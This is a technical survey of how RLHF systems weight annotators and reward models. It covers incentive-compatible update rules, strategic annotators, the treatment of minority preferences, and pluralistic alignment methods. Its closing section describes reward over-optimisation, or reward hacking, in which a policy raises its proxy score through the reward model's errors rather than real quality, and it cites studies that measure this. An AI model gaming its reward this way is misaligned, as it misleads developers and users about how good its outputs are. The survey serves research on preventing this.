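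This matters for regret. Hao and Duan prove that Hedge is untruthful, but that doesn't imply that its regret is large. With one pair per round, a shift of $\eta/4$ in a report changes its squared loss by at most $\eta/2$. Adding this to Hedge's usual bound for squared loss gives a regret, measured against the best annotator's true beliefs, of at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}$$

Setting $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, which must be at most ½, makes the total $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$. This is a third lower than the bound Hao and Duan prove for their mechanism with honest annotators. The average regret goes to zero as $T$ grows, even though every annotator exaggerates a little.

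The linear factor is still the safer choice when the learning rate is high, but at low rates the two forms give nearly the same incentives.

### When influence is a share of the total

An annotator's influence on the weighted average depends on their share of the total weight. Hao and Duan assume that annotators maximise their raw weight. If annotators care about their share instead, the linear factor no longer makes truthful reporting optimal.

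Consider an annotator with a small share. Let $S_1$ be the total weight the others will have if the first response wins, and $S_0$ the total if it loses. The annotator's new share is roughly their new weight divided by one of these totals, so weight is worth more after an outcome that hurts everyone else. With the linear factor and squared loss, the best report becomes

$$P = \frac{b\,S_0}{b\,S_0 + (1-b)\,S_1}$$

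Suppose the others all report 0.9 and the annotator believes 0.8. The annotator's best report is 0.71 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.78 with $\alpha = 0.12$. It is further from the others' reports than the annotator's belief is, because the others would lose the most weight if the outcome they think unlikely occurred.

With log loss and $\eta = 1$, the same annotator should report 0. Their share then grows tenfold if the second response wins and falls to zero if it loses. They give the second response a 20% chance of winning, so on average they expect their share to double, while an honest report would raise it by 11%.

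Roughgarden and Schrijvers point to a 1989 study by Bayarri and DeGroot on how an expert should report to gain relative weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues also looked for updates that combine honest reporting with low regret in *No-regret and incentive-compatible online learning* (2020). One way to protect the share in the next round is to compare each loss with the weighted average loss, $\bar\ell = \sum_k w_k \ell_k$:

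$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i\left(1 - \eta\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\right)$$

If the weights sum to 1 before the update, they still do afterwards, so no normalising step distorts the incentive. An annotator's own loss enters their new share as $-\eta\, w_i(1-w_i)\,\ell_i$, and their report doesn't affect the other terms. With squared loss, an annotator therefore maximises their expected share by reporting honestly. If everyone is honest and $\eta$ is at most ½, the argument used for the linear form gives the same regret bound, $\ln N/\eta + \eta T$.

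The protection against misreporting covers only the next round. An annotator's share two rounds ahead also depends on the square of their next share, so an annotator who looks further ahead may still gain by misreporting.

### When the target itself is absolute loss

Roughgarden and Schrijvers mostly study absolute loss, $|P-y|$, for which the linear factor does not always make truthful reporting the way to maximise expected weight. In their example, one expert believes the probability of an outcome is 0.49 and another believes it is 1. To maximise expected weight, the first reports 0 and the second reports 1. The two reports tie, although the experts' true beliefs average 0.745.

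Their motivating case is the election site FiveThirtyEight, which published pollster ratings based mainly on absolute error and whether the candidate leading in the poll won. A low rating could cost a pollster business, so pollsters had reason to care about their ratings.

A system can make experts honest by changing how it updates the weights, even if it still judges its own predictions by absolute loss. But the guarantees are weaker than with honest experts. In the long run, the system's loss is at most the following multiple of the best expert's:

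| System | Honest experts | Selfish experts, truthful update |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the outcome with more weight | 2 | 3.41 |
| Picks at random in proportion to weight | 1 | 2.62 |

When experts are selfish, the standard update can lead to at least 4 times the best expert's loss in the first kind of system. Under mild technical conditions, no update can reduce the loss to 2 times the best expert's in the first kind, or to the best expert's loss in the second. Average regret under absolute loss therefore can't vanish when experts are selfish. In the paper's simulations, the truthful updates did substantially better than the standard ones.

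A developer who averages preference probabilities can avoid this result by measuring the system's own performance with squared loss too. The result matters more when the system must pick a winner and is scored by how many times it picks the wrong one.

### Averages, medians and agreement

Hao and Duan compare their mechanism with three other ways of combining reports. They prove that under each of the three, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

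The paper's worst case for the plain average has one labeler who always gives the winner a probability of 1, while the others are so wrong that the average has a squared loss of at least ½. Because equal weights never change, the system loses at least ½ in every round, while the best labeler loses nothing.

The median has the same weakness, since one perfect annotator can't move it. Whether it encourages honesty depends on what annotators want. If each annotator wants the result to be as close as possible to their own view, the median gives them no reason to lie, which is a classic result from voting theory. In Hao and Duan's first paper, only the annotator whose report is the median gets any weight, so everyone tries to be the median. It is then an equilibrium for all of them to report the same arbitrary number.

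Expectation–maximisation gives more weight to annotators who agree with the majority. Suppose the system rates all five annotators at 70% accuracy, based on the equivalent of ten earlier labels each, and four of them vote for the first response. If the fifth agrees, their estimated accuracy rises to 73%, and if they disagree, it falls to 64%. The fifth annotator therefore gains weight by joining the majority, even if they think the first response has only a 30% chance of winning.

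For the regret result, Hao and Duan assume that one annotator is always right and all the others are always wrong. EM can then converge to the majority's answers and have a loss of 1 in every round. Their own mechanism would identify the right annotator, but it has an advantage over EM because it uses the outcomes.

### One annotator at a time

Asking every annotator about every pair is expensive, so the second paper adds a version that asks only one annotator per round. The system picks the annotator at random, with probability proportional to weight, and trains the policy on that annotator's report alone. It then updates only that annotator's weight.

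The standard method for this setting is EXP3, a version of Hedge that divides each loss by the probability of picking that annotator. This makes the loss estimates correct on average, but it raises the effective learning rate. With five equally weighted annotators, a rate of 0.2 acts like a rate of 1, and an annotator whose belief is 0.8 again does best by reporting 0.90.

Hao and Duan return to a linear factor, which makes honesty optimal for expected weight. Each weight is

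$$w_i = (1-\beta)\,\gamma_i + \beta$$

where $\gamma_i$ starts at 1 and shrinks with the annotator's losses, and $\beta$ is a floor that keeps everyone in the running. They set $\beta = 2\sqrt{N\ln N/(7T)}$ and claim a regret of at most $2\sqrt{7NT\ln N}$.

The proof of this bound contains an error. One step replaces the annotators' average loss with $2\beta$ times that loss, which is valid only if $\beta$ is at least ½. But the proof assumes that $\beta$ is at most ½, and the formula for $\beta$ tends to zero as $T$ grows.

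The error matters in practice. Suppose the best of five annotators has an average squared loss of 0.15 and the others have 0.25. Over a long run, every $\gamma_i$ shrinks until the floor makes up most of each weight, and the system goes back to picking almost at random. Its chance of picking the best annotator is only about 37% at the end of a 10,000-round run and about 22% at the end of a 40,000-round run, barely above the 20% of a random pick. The average regret therefore doesn't vanish.

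Hao and Duan's simulation doesn't show the problem because the best of its five annotators is nearly perfect, with errors of at most 0.1. That annotator's weight hardly shrinks, and the probability of picking them reaches nearly 0.8 after 2,500 rounds.

### What the experiments test

The first paper's simulation uses pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, but draws the labelers' probabilities and the outcomes at random. Hao and Duan report that with 100 labelers, the plain average had positive regret that didn't fall over time, while their mechanism's average regret approached zero. This is hard to reconcile with random draws. If the probabilities were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each labeler's expected squared loss would be 0.333 and the plain average's would be 0.251, so the plain average's regret would be negative. The simulated labelers must have differed in some way that favored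 weighting.

In the second paper's main simulation, one of five workers has errors between 0 and 0.1. The others' errors are centered on 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so three of them do worse than someone who always answers 0.5. After 500 rounds of 20 prompts, the good worker has over 90% of the weight. This is an easy test, because few real groups of annotators have one near-perfect member and no one else who deserves weight.

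In a comparison with 50 workers, again with 20 prompts per round, Hedge and the new mechanism use the same learning rate, but Hedge's average regret stays well above zero while the new mechanism's falls. Workers exaggerating to gain weight can't explain this difference. Even at a learning rate of ½, the highest the regret proof allows, a worker who believes 0.8 would maximise their weight by reporting about 0.802. The simulated workers probably exaggerated far more than was in their interest.

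The experiments with real data involve spectrum sensing, in which radios judge whether a channel is busy or idle. The dataset covers about 500,000 WiFi transmissions over four channels, recorded with five software-defined radios. It also includes probabilities that each channel was in use, which serve as the workers' beliefs. Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer "busy" or "idle". They used 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test prompts.

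They compared their mechanism with EM, Hedge, the median, a Bayesian estimate of each worker's accuracy, and Liu and Etesami's weighted majority vote. Their mechanism had the highest win rate at every size of GPT-2 they tried, and the median had the second highest. With 15 or 25 workers instead of 5, the mechanism's win rate fell slightly but stayed above the median's.

The win rate is the share of test prompts that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original model gets wrong. This is an odd measure because it ignores prompts on which fine-tuning turned a right answer into a wrong one. A model that always gave the opposite of the original model's answer would get the highest possible win rate, however inaccurate it was. Plain accuracy would have been more informative.

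These experiments show how the weights change under assumed misreporting. None of the experiments involved people who chose what to report, so they don't show whether annotators would notice the incentive or act on it.

### Outcomes that someone can check

The incentive to report honestly comes entirely from checking reports against the later outcome. The second paper therefore uses the examples of traffic, where road detectors can verify reports, and spectrum sensing, where a radio network can check whether a channel was busy by decoding packets afterwards. Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing lacks this kind of verification.

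Mistakes in the outcomes also distort the reports. If each recorded outcome is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the best report under the linear factor is

$$P = (1-2\epsilon)\,b + \epsilon$$

With 5% random errors, an annotator who believes the probability is 0.9 should report 0.86. The distortion never exceeds the error rate $\epsilon$, so random errors do little harm. Systematic errors are more serious, because if customers reliably choose flattering answers over accurate ones, the mechanism rewards annotators for predicting those choices.

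Annotators may be able to gain weight without reporting false probabilities. Weights start at 1 and can only fall, so an annotator who skips a pair loses no weight. An honest report of 0.5 always incurs a squared loss of 0.25, which gives annotators a reason to avoid the hard pairs where their help is most needed.

New accounts are another risk. With $\alpha = 0.12$ and an average loss of 0.15, a good annotator's weight falls to 0.16 after 100 batches. If newcomers start at 1, that annotator could get six times the weight by signing up again under another name. Hao and Duan's result assumes that newcomers start with less weight than established annotators. This removes the incentive to open a new account, but accurate newcomers then need time to catch up.

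### Annotators who want to change the policy

Some of Hao and Duan's examples of misreporting have motives other than gaining weight. Weather forecasters with a "wet bias" may report a 5% chance of rain as 25%. Hao and Duan describe this as an attempt to gain influence, but Roughgarden and Schrijvers, whom they cite, say that forecasters do it because people dislike being surprised by rain. In another example, a user rates a response 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards their real opinion. A larger weight is useful to that user only as a way to change the overall rating.

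The linear factor does little to deter an annotator who misreports to influence the policy. Suppose an annotator with a fifth of the weight believes 0.6 but wants the policy to learn that the first response is better. Reporting 1 instead of 0.6 immediately raises the weighted average by 0.08. With $\alpha = 0.12$, it lowers the annotator's expected weight by about 2% if the batch contains only that pair, and by about 0.04% if it contains 50. In the last round, losing weight doesn't reduce the annotator's influence, since there are no later reports to weight.

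*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies labelers who care about the final policy. Each of $k$ labelers has their own reward function and labels a fixed set of pairs, either honestly or as if they had a different reward function. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward across labelers. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a policy they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do.

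They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One of them maximises a cautious estimate of average reward, and a single strategic labeler can make its policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one labeler disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. This gives the labeler great influence over which policy the system chooses.

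With $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case, which is 10% for ten labelers. The proof uses a result from voting theory that a strategyproof rule for three or more options must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter gives a low average reward when everyone else wants the opposite, and the two options may be ones that nobody values. More data doesn't help, because the limit holds even with exact knowledge of every reported preference.

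Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the limit by also assuming that a policy can adjust each feature of its behavior independently. Their method estimates each labeler's reward function separately and takes the median of each parameter, so exaggerating a preference has little effect. To allow for estimation error, it then picks the policy with the highest worst-case average reward.

The method is only approximately strategyproof. The amount an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs each annotator labels. One term in the bound on lost reward is proportional to $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of annotators, so with ten times as many annotators, each would have to label 100 times as many pairs to keep that term from growing. The guarantee is therefore weak for human annotators who label a few dozen pairs each.

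In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask which rules are strategyproof when people report their preferences directly rather than having them estimated. They show that under every strategyproof rule, the other participants' reports determine a menu of model behaviors for each person, and the rule selects that person's favourite from it.

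Voting separately on each choice between two responses satisfies this condition. Each annotator's report counts only as a vote for one response, so overstating a preference achieves nothing. But a slight preference then counts as much as a strong one.

A random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery and gives them their favourite model, is also strategyproof because no report can change anyone's chance of winning. Hao and Duan's version with one annotator per round also uses a lottery, but each annotator's chance of selection depends on how well they have predicted the outcomes. An annotator whose tastes differ from the customers' therefore has to choose between pushing the policy towards their own preferences and keeping a good chance of selection.

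## What if annotators disagree because they want different things?

Accuracy weighting can give almost no weight to an annotator with unusual tastes, even if they answer honestly and make no mistakes. If most of the observed preferences come from a larger group, members of a smaller group will look inaccurate, and so will reward models trained on their choices.

### How a minority loses its weight

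Suppose 70% of the labels come from one group and 30% from another, on pairs where the two groups prefer different responses. Each group has its own reward model, which gives a probability of 0.9 to that group's choice and 0.1 to the other's. When a label comes from the majority, the majority's model has a log loss of 0.11 and the minority's model has 2.30. When a label comes from the minority, the losses are the other way round. The majority's model therefore gains an average lead per pair of

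$$(0.7 - 0.3)\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 0.88$$

With $\eta = 1$, if seven of ten pairs have the majority's label and three have the minority's, the majority's model gets $9^4$, or 6,561, times the weight of the minority's. The weighted average then gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.9, the same as the majority's model gives on its own.

Gentler settings only delay the minority's loss of influence. With squared loss and $\eta = ½$, reaching the same ratio takes about 55 pairs. If both models predict the undisputed pairs equally well, a minority that agrees with the majority 90% of the time keeps its influence for about ten times as many pairs, but then loses it on the pairs where the two disagree.

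Ignoring the minority also makes the predictions worse. Once the majority's model has all the weight, the average log loss is 0.76 per pair. Equal weights would give each response a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69.

A developer could instead find the mixture of the two groups' models that best explains the labels. If the majority's model has weight $w$, the mixture gives the majority's choice a probability of $0.1 + 0.8w$. The labels are most probable when this equals 0.7, so $w = 0.75$. The average loss is then 0.61, the lowest possible for any constant prediction. The weight is slightly above 0.7 because each model gives the other group's choice a probability of 0.1.

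The two methods give such different weights because they assume different things about where the labels came from. Under log loss with $\eta = 1$, the update assumes that one model, A or B, produced every label, and the probability it gives to the whole dataset is

$$\tfrac12 \prod_t P_{A,t} + \tfrac12 \prod_t P_{B,t}$$

where $P_{A,t}$ is the probability that model A gave to the winner of pair $t$. The mixture assumes that each label came from a newly drawn annotator, so the probability is

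$$\prod_t \big(w P_{A,t} + (1-w) P_{B,t}\big)$$

Seven labels against three are strong evidence about which single model produced all ten, but weak evidence about the proportions of a mixed population.

A weight of 0.75 still doesn't protect the minority if the system always picks the more probable response. The majority's choice has a probability of 0.7 on every disputed pair, so the system picks it every time. To protect the minority, their share has to affect the responses people get.

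### Weights that depend on the context

One way to do this is to work out which preferences apply to each request. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train a mixture of reward models whose weights depend on the prompt and on what the user wants. They motivate it with a theorem about the loss of a single Bradley–Terry model. Suppose there are $K$ groups, each making up at least a share $\rho$ of the annotators on every prompt. The average log loss of any single model is then at least

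$$H + 2\rho K\, \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(\bar p_k)\big]$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the probability that group $k$ prefers the first response, averaged over the response pairs for prompt $x$, and the variance is across groups. $H$ is the loss of an ideal predictor that is given every annotator's group.

Averaging over pairs makes the bound much weaker than it needs to be. If both responses come independently from the same language model, and their order is arbitrary, every group's average is 0.5, so the variance is zero. The argument also works on each pair separately, which fixes the problem.

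When groups of annotators want different things, extra reward models improve predictions only if the system can identify which model applies. The theorem does not show that several models predict better than one without that information. Suppose the two groups in the example follow their models exactly, so that members choose the other group's favourite 10% of the time. Knowing each annotator's group would give a loss of 0.33, and the pair-by-pair bound for a single model is 0.52. The best single model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.66 and has a loss of 0.64. A mixture of models must also predict 0.66 if the annotator's group is unknown, so it has the same loss. The gap between 0.33 and 0.64 comes from not knowing the group.

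MiCRo handles this in two stages. Shen and colleagues first attach several output heads to a frozen reward model and train them on ordinary preference pairs, together with a gating network called a router. They then collect a few pairs with a note about what the user wants, such as scientific rigor or easy instructions, and train the router further:

1. The router reads the prompt and the note, and gives each head $k$ a weight $f_k$.
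2. For each labeled pair, a Hedge step turns these into target weights proportional to $f_k\, e^{-\ell_k/\tau}$, where $\ell_k$ is the head's log loss and $\tau$ is the temperature.
3. The router trains to output the targets, and the process repeats.

The calculation for each pair starts from the router's current weights, so losses don't accumulate across pairs as they do in ordinary Hedge. At $\tau = 1$ this is expectation–maximisation for a mixture, and without any notes the weight on the majority's model would settle at 0.75 in the 70/30 example. Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or lower, which gives nearly all of each pair's target weight to the head that predicted it best. The router then learns how often each head is best in a given context, which would put the majority's weight at about 0.70, so the minority's model keeps some weight in both cases.

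They tested MiCRo on HelpSteer2, which rates responses on five attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, and on RPR, which has nine, including humor and scientific rigor. For each attribute, the test was to pick the response that scored higher on it. Average accuracies were:

| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0 | 78.4 |
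| HyRe, with 16 labeled test pairs per attribute | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| MiCRo, with 50 labeled training pairs per attribute | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| MiCRo's heads, weighted by HyRe | 78.8 | 89.7 |

A single model struggled on RPR because some of the preferences in it conflict. The model was right on 88% of the humor pairs but only 33% of the scientific rigor pairs. One of MiCRo's heads was right on 95% of the rigor pairs and 35% of the humor pairs, so the mixture had separated the conflicting preferences.

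The router didn't always find the right head. On creativity, the best head was right 90% of the time, but the routed combination was right only 63% of the time, or 67% with three times as many labeled pairs. When the heads were trained on a large general dataset, the advantage over a single model on RPR also shrank to 1.1 points (81.1% against 80.0%). These tests use attributes as stand-ins for people, so they don't show whether a router could identify what a real user wants from an ordinary conversation. Shen and colleagues leave that question to future work.

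### Matching the share of people

When nothing is known about the user, a system can still try to reflect how opinion divides. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward function $r_j$ a vote with weight $w_j$, so the ensemble's support for response A over B is

$$\hat p(A \succ B) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]$$

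The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, this equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In the 70/30 example, two opposed reward functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would be calibrated. The method needs several votes on each pair, but no information about who cast them or which groups the voters belong to.

The ensemble can be small even if the population is large. If a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error of their vote share would be at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five reward functions are therefore enough for an error of 0.01. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares, so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one in stages:

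1. Train a reward model to predict the share of votes for each response, instead of the majority's choice.
2. Subtract the ensemble's current prediction from the true share on each pair.
3. Train another reward model to predict what is left.
4. Refit all the weights and return to step 2.

If 70% of annotators prefer A and the ensemble gives A all its votes, the next model's target is −0.3. Its output can't go below zero, so training pushes it strongly towards B. Like boosting, the method directs each new model to the pairs that the existing ones get wrong, but here the error to be corrected is the 30% of annotators who prefer B.

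Halpern and colleagues trained eight models on each of four datasets and compared the ensembles with a theoretical limit for a single reward function, which must give all its support to one response. Two to four models were enough to beat that limit on every dataset, and the improvement tapered off at about six models.

An ensemble can beat this limit without learning anything. If it combines any reward function and its exact opposite with equal weights, it predicts 0.5 on every pair, and its squared error is lower than the limit by $0.75 - m$, where $m$ is the average majority share. This ensemble would beat the limit on MultiPref, where the average majority was 63%, and on HelpSteer2 (74%). It would not beat it on PersonalLLM (76%) or a set of Reddit summaries (84%), so the result on those two datasets is better evidence that the models had learned something. A more informative baseline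 would be one ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the vote shares, because it can directly predict a share such as 0.7.

Halpern and colleagues propose training one policy per reward function, which gives a set of distinct policies that a single probability can't provide. A system could then show several answers side by side, choose the policy that suits a particular user, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. With random selection, the minority in the 70/30 example would get its preferred kind of answer about 30% of the time.

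An ensemble can match the share of people who prefer each response in every pair and still contain the wrong viewpoints. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. Every pair would also split evenly if half ranked them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, so pairwise comparisons can't distinguish the two populations. An ensemble with the second set of rankings would be perfectly calibrated to the first population, yet half its policies would favour B, which is nobody's first choice in that population.

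An ensemble could also contain extreme viewpoints. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often without losing too much calibration, but the guarantee is weak in practice. On MultiPref, even the best reward function must disagree with a random annotator about 37% of the time. With an initial calibration error of 0.01, a function would count as an outlier under the theorem only if it disagreed more than 100% of the time, so no function would qualify.

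### Raising the weight of the worst-served group

The exponential update can also protect a minority if the sign of the loss is reversed. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, increase the weight of a group $g$ when the policy predicts its preferences badly:

$$w_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_g\, e^{+\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h w_h\, e^{+\eta \ell_h}}$$

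These weights apply to the groups' training examples instead of to votes. Suppose the policy gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.7 in the 70/30 example. The majority's loss is then 0.36 and the minority's is 1.20. If the groups start with equal weights, one round with $\eta = 1$ gives the minority 0.7 of the weight and the majority 0.3. Training then moves the policy towards the minority's choice, and the process balances when each group's choice has a probability of 0.5 and both groups have a loss of 0.69.

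The method treats training as a game in which the policy is updated to reduce the weighted loss and the weights are updated to increase it. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss approaches the lowest achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps if the loss is convex. This applies when only the last layer is trained.

They also put the group's name in the prompt. A policy can then answer each group differently, which removes the conflict in the example. The weights still help groups that have less data or are harder to predict.

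In their main experiment, the researchers trained a two-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The robust version improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The two worst-served countries were apparently Egypt and Japan, whose answers the starting model was already worse at predicting. Lack of data was probably not the main problem, since Japan had the most data of the five. But the researchers recorded each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so the data left out the views of anyone who chose a different answer.

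MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the same aim, with explicit reward models. It learns a reward model for each group and trains the policy to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. If the groups are unknown, it clusters the data by preference. Comparing the groups' rewards requires a common scale, but Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary offset in each reward model, which could make the wrong group look worst off.

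Careless annotators can mislead both methods. A group that answers at random has an average loss of at least 0.69 whatever the policy does. Once the policy predicts the other groups better than that, the robust update keeps moving weight to the random group, and the rest have less and less influence on training. Accuracy weighting would discard the random group, but it would also discard a minority with sincere preferences. The loss alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. One remedy is to subtract from each group's loss the loss that a model trained only on that group would have. The difference is about zero for random answers and large for a neglected minority.

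Protecting the worst-off group can also reduce average performance. Ramesh and colleagues offer a compromise that minimises a weighted sum of the average loss and the worst group's loss, but leave the developer to choose the weights. They acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

### Weighting groups by past alignment

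More recent methods give every group some weight at each step. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, use a federated system, in which each group keeps its preference data private. A central server sends the policy's answers to the groups, and each group returns only scores between 0 and 1. The server keeps a moving average $h_g$ of each group's scores, made up of 80% of the old average and 20% of the latest score, and sets the weights to

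$$w_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. Because the formula uses an average instead of a running total, the ratio between the weights stays constant as long as the gap between the averages does. This prevents one group from gradually taking over, as can happen under Hedge.

Srewa and colleagues tested three small language models on two collections of survey questions, one covering different countries and the other covering demographic groups in the United States. With adaptive weights, the worst-off group's score was up to 28% higher than with a plain average of the groups' rewards, and average scores were usually higher than when training used only the lowest reward. But with the smallest model, using the lowest reward gave an average of 0.823 on one task, against 0.780 for the adaptive weights.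 On another task, with a different model, the adaptive weights raised the average from 0.434 to 0.499 but lowered the worst-off group's score from 0.294 to 0.285.

Some of these differences may not come from the weights. When the groups' scores differ enough, the server combines them as

$$\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{w_g r_g}\Big)$$

where $r_g$ is group $g$'s score. With many groups, this is close to their weighted average divided by $N$. With eight groups, the reward is therefore about an eighth as large as a plain average, while the penalty for drifting from the reference policy stays the same. Unless the training code rescales the reward, the adaptive method also trains more cautiously. A fair test would give all the methods rewards of the same size.

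Srewa and colleagues also used the same model's predictions of each group's opinions as the target answers for both training and testing the policy. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports similar gains in fairness with one language model, and notes that its survey data may make different groups unusually easy to satisfy at the same time. Neither study tested long answers, where groups could disagree about much more than which option to choose.

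### Accuracy, personal choice, representation or protection

In the 70/30 example, the four aims lead to very different results:

| Aim | Weight on the majority's model | Probability given to the majority's choice | Loss for the majority | Loss for the minority | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| Each user's own preference | 1 for majority users, 0 for minority users | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
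| Representation by share | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Protection of the worst-off group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Accuracy is the right aim when a question has a factual answer. If 30% of annotators believe that a false answer is true, a system shouldn't give that answer 30% of the time, or give those annotators the most weight in training. Accuracy weighting needs outcomes that don't depend on anyone's taste, such as whether a program passes a test or whether a checkable claim is true. It fails when the "correct" outcome is just what most people chose. A developer can reduce this risk by learning the weights only from pairs with checkable answers and using them only on similar questions.

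For matters such as length, tone and humor, there is little reason to let other users outvote one user. Weighting by user has the lowest losses in the table, but the system needs either a description of what the user wants or a few of their choices, as in HyRe. This method works poorly for new users and for people whose stated wishes are vague. Halpern and colleagues also warn that extreme personalization can create echo chambers.

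Even with an accurate reward model for each user, some users can end up with worse policies. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, point out that some reward models are much harder to train a policy on than others. In simulated robot tasks, they first trained policies for users with easier rewards, then used those policies as starting points for the harder ones. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best competing method. The users were computer programs with preferences about speed, energy use or height, so it isn't clear how common the problem is with language models.

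Representation by share makes sense when one system serves many people and knows little about each of them. It requires several annotators per pair, or reliable information about the size of each group. The shares come from the annotators, who may not be representative of the users. If the minority makes up half of a system's users but supplied only 30% of its labels, the majority's fitted weight is still 0.75. A system also can't represent everyone by share when it has to give a single answer, such as a rule that applies to all users. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on highly contested questions.

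The case for protecting the worst-off group is strongest when a bad answer would do that group serious harm. For example, if a small group of patients needs different safety advice, the advice they get should not depend on how many of them labeled data. This approach needs group labels, or clusters that stand in for them, and losses that are comparable between groups. If the developer defines the groups broadly, a minority within one of them gets no protection. If the groups are very narrow, a few unusual or careless annotators can determine how the policy behaves for everyone.

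A single request can involve more than one of these aims. When someone asks about a drug, the correct dose is a matter of fact, while the length and tone of the answer are matters of taste. An annotator's overall preference between two answers reflects both, so a developer who wants to weight correctness and style differently has to collect separate judgements of each.

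## Does accuracy weighting protect a model trained on the combined reward?

Accuracy weighting partly protects a model trained on the combined reward. It can remove a poor reward model before training starts, but it can't correct an error that all the reward models share. A reward model that was accurate when the system set its weight may also stop being accurate as the policy changes.

### Over-optimisation

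A reward model's score reflects a response's true quality plus some error, and a policy can raise its score by increasing either one. Suppose quality and error are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across responses. If a system generates 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that response scores about 3.5 on average, of which about 1.8 is true quality and the rest is error.

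In this example, choosing from more responses still improves quality. In practice, quality can stall or fall because training moves the policy towards unusual responses, where the reward model makes much larger errors. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Measuring it with human judges would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model. The gold model labels preference pairs, other reward models learn from those labels, and a policy trains against one of them. The gold model then scores the policy's responses. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

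$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

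Weights learned on a fixed set of pairs reflect accuracy only on responses like those in the set. HyRe's learned weights improved best-of-N sampling, but the language model in that test was not trained on the weighted reward.

### Equal accuracy can hide large differences

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that we can sometimes learn little about a reward model from its accuracy on held-out pairs. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences. For each task and model size, this gave 25 reward models whose accuracies had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

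The reward models agreed much less when they had to choose among new responses. On summaries and helpful dialogue, two models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Each also gave much lower scores to the responses the other had picked. Training a policy against one reward model reduced the agreement between models further.

These 25 models were almost equally accurate, so an accuracy update would have had little basis for weighting one above another. With enough pairs, it would still have put nearly all the weight on one of them, and the policy would then have been trained on a reward with that model's particular errors.

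### How well ensembles work

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to compare the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a variance penalty as ways to combine an ensemble's rewards. Each ensemble contained five reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. All five trained on the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

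They first tested best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean eventually over-optimised, but the two cautious rules did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance.

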